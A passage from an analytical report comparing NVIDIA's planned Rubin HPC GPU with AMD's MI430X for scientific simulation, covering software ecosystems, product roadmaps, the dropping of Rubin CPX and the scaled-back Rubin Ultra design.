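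A fourfold gain from software would close most of a fivefold gap in hardware. But software can't raise a chip's peak FP64 rate, and a simulation that already runs close to the hardware's limit can't speed up that much. NVIDIA also has a strong commercial reason to devote 1.2 million GPU hours to popular language models, while a climate model with a few hundred users is unlikely to get the same attention.

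AMD's equivalent of CUDA is ROCm, a largely open-source collection of compilers, libraries and other tools. It includes HIP, a programming interface similar enough to CUDA that conversion tools can translate much of the code. Most of the remaining work is tuning the code and replacing libraries that exist only for NVIDIA.

The largest laboratories have already done much of the work of moving their software to AMD GPUs, which Frontier and El Capitan use. Oak Ridge, which operates Frontier, can take that software to Discovery. Industry has some experience too. The energy company ENI owns HPC6, a machine with AMD GPUs that AMD described in 2025 as the world's largest commercial supercomputer. NVIDIA's bigger software collection may matter little to these users, but it may be the deciding factor for a small university group with one CUDA program and nobody to convert it.

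The size of NVIDIA's software lead is therefore well established, but it can't be converted into a general speed advantage. A laboratory can test part of the lead now by running its own programs on current AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and measuring how close each program comes to the hardware's limits.

### Which AMD chip will Rubin HPC face?

By the time Rubin HPC ships, the MI430X may no longer belong to AMD's newest generation. In July, AMD promised new GPUs every year through 2030, with the MI500 series coming in 2027 (*AAI 2026*, 2026). ServeTheHome reports that the MI600 series will follow in 2028. AMD has given no details of the MI600 beyond calling its architecture "CDNA Next".

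| Year | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | MI455X | Rubin |
| 2027 | MI430X, MI500 series | Rubin Ultra |
| 2028 | MI600 series | Rubin HPC, Feynman |

A newer AMD generation won't necessarily be better for simulation. The MI455X is 94 per cent slower at FP64 than the older MI355X, and AMD hasn't said whether the MI500 or MI600 series will include a version with high FP64 speed. If AMD repeats the pattern of the MI400 series, with the AI chip first and the scientific chip about a year later, a scientific MI500 could appear in 2028, though that is a guess based on a single generation.

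Oak Ridge has chosen the MI430X for Discovery, which is due in 2028. This suggests that the chip will still matter then, although AMD's roadmap has two newer series by that date. Laboratories often prefer a chip that has already been in production for a year, and the specifications for a national machine have to be fixed early. The MI430X is therefore a reasonable rival for Rubin HPC in 2028. It is also the only AMD chip with enough published figures for a comparison. For a machine due in 2029 or later, a laboratory should also ask AMD about its later chips.

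In 2027, the MI430X will compete with the current Rubin. That comparison is much firmer because both companies have published FP64 and memory figures, though AMD's are still projections.

Rubin HPC may also face competition from NVIDIA's own next generation, Feynman, due in the same year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes a design with dies stacked on top of each other. Stacking could provide more silicon and shorter connections to memory, both of which would help simulation. NVIDIA hasn't said how much FP64 performance Feynman will have, so it could be as weak in FP64 as the B300 or strong enough to compete with Rubin HPC.

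### What happened to Rubin CPX

NVIDIA may change or cancel Rubin HPC before 2028, as it did with Rubin CPX, another specialized GPU in the Rubin family. It announced Rubin CPX in September 2025 for prefill, the phase in which a language model processes the whole prompt at once. The model uses each weight for thousands of tokens during prefill, so this phase needs a lot of arithmetic but little memory bandwidth. Decode, the phase in which the model writes its answer, is limited by memory instead.

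NVIDIA designed Rubin CPX to avoid paying for bandwidth that prefill can't use. The chip used 128 gigabytes of GDDR7, the cheaper memory found in graphics cards, instead of HBM. It could do 20 petaflops of ordinary FP4 arithmetic with 2 terabytes per second of bandwidth, or 10,000 operations per byte. The main Rubin GPU, as specified at the time, could do about 1,600 operations per byte.

The first reaction was enthusiastic. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025), in *Another Giant Leap*, called the chip a "game changer" and estimated that its memory would cost a fifth as much as Rubin's. They expected it to force all of NVIDIA's competitors to rework their plans. NVIDIA planned to release the chip at the end of 2026.

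NVIDIA dropped Rubin CPX six months after announcing it. The company's chief executive didn't mention the chip in the main keynote in March 2026, and the slides featured the Groq 3 LPU, a chip for fast decoding, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap* (2026). Buck then confirmed to the press that NVIDIA had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on the LPU.

Accounts differ on whether Rubin CPX was cancelled or delayed. Lockwood's *Rubin CPX* lists the chip as cancelled and replaced by Groq. Zuhair's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* describes it as delayed and possibly returning with Feynman in 2028. Buck's comments partly support both accounts. He called CPX "still a good idea" and said NVIDIA would think about it more for the next generation, but he didn't promise a product. Either way, a customer who had planned a system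 around Rubin CPX for the end of 2026 would not have received the chip by then.

Buck's reasons could also apply to Rubin HPC. He said existing GPUs were sufficient for prefill, that customers could speed it up by adding more of them, and that NVIDIA could bring only so many chips to market in one year. Similarly, laboratories can run simulations on Rubin GPUs, and NVIDIA's engineers will be busy with Feynman in 2028. Rubin HPC is 13 to 25 months away, about as far off as Rubin CPX was when NVIDIA announced it.

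There are also reasons to expect that NVIDIA won't drop Rubin HPC as it did Rubin CPX. The LPU gave NVIDIA a more valuable product for the same AI customers, but no known chip would take Rubin HPC's place. Patel and colleagues thought NVIDIA's rivals had nothing like Rubin CPX, so dropping it conceded little. If NVIDIA dropped Rubin HPC, AMD would have the market for dedicated simulation GPUs largely to itself. A signed supercomputer contract would make cancellation much harder, because NVIDIA would have to supply something at least as good. Until a laboratory announces an order, outsiders can't tell whether such a contract exists.

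A change in specifications is more likely than a cancellation. NVIDIA first specified 13 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the current Rubin, raised the figure to 20.5 and later 22, then cut it to 19.2. AMD has so far only raised its projections for the MI430X, but it also made them before it had a finished product to measure.

### Rubin Ultra and the four-die problem

NVIDIA's other precedent is Rubin Ultra, which is relevant to how Rubin HPC may be built. The company originally planned to put four compute dies in one Rubin Ultra package, twice as many as in Rubin. TechSpot reports that NVIDIA has since scaled the design back, but doesn't give a reason.

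NVIDIA hasn't abandoned Rubin Ultra itself. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) describes Rubin Ultra NVL576, a multi-rack system that the company presented in March. Buck said at the same event that NVIDIA could connect 576 GPUs by adding a second layer of NVLink switches. NVIDIA can therefore build bigger systems by linking more GPUs, even if each GPU has fewer dies. This works well for AI models that can be split across many chips, but less well for simulations that exchange many small messages.

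If NVIDIA found the four-die package too difficult or expensive to make, Rubin HPC could have the same problem, since it would also need four dies of today's design. With only three, it would fall short of its core count and, at Rubin's FP64 rate per core, reach about 50 teraflops instead of 58. A denser manufacturing process would avoid the problem, and there may be no problem if NVIDIA scaled back Rubin Ultra for reasons that apply only to AI.
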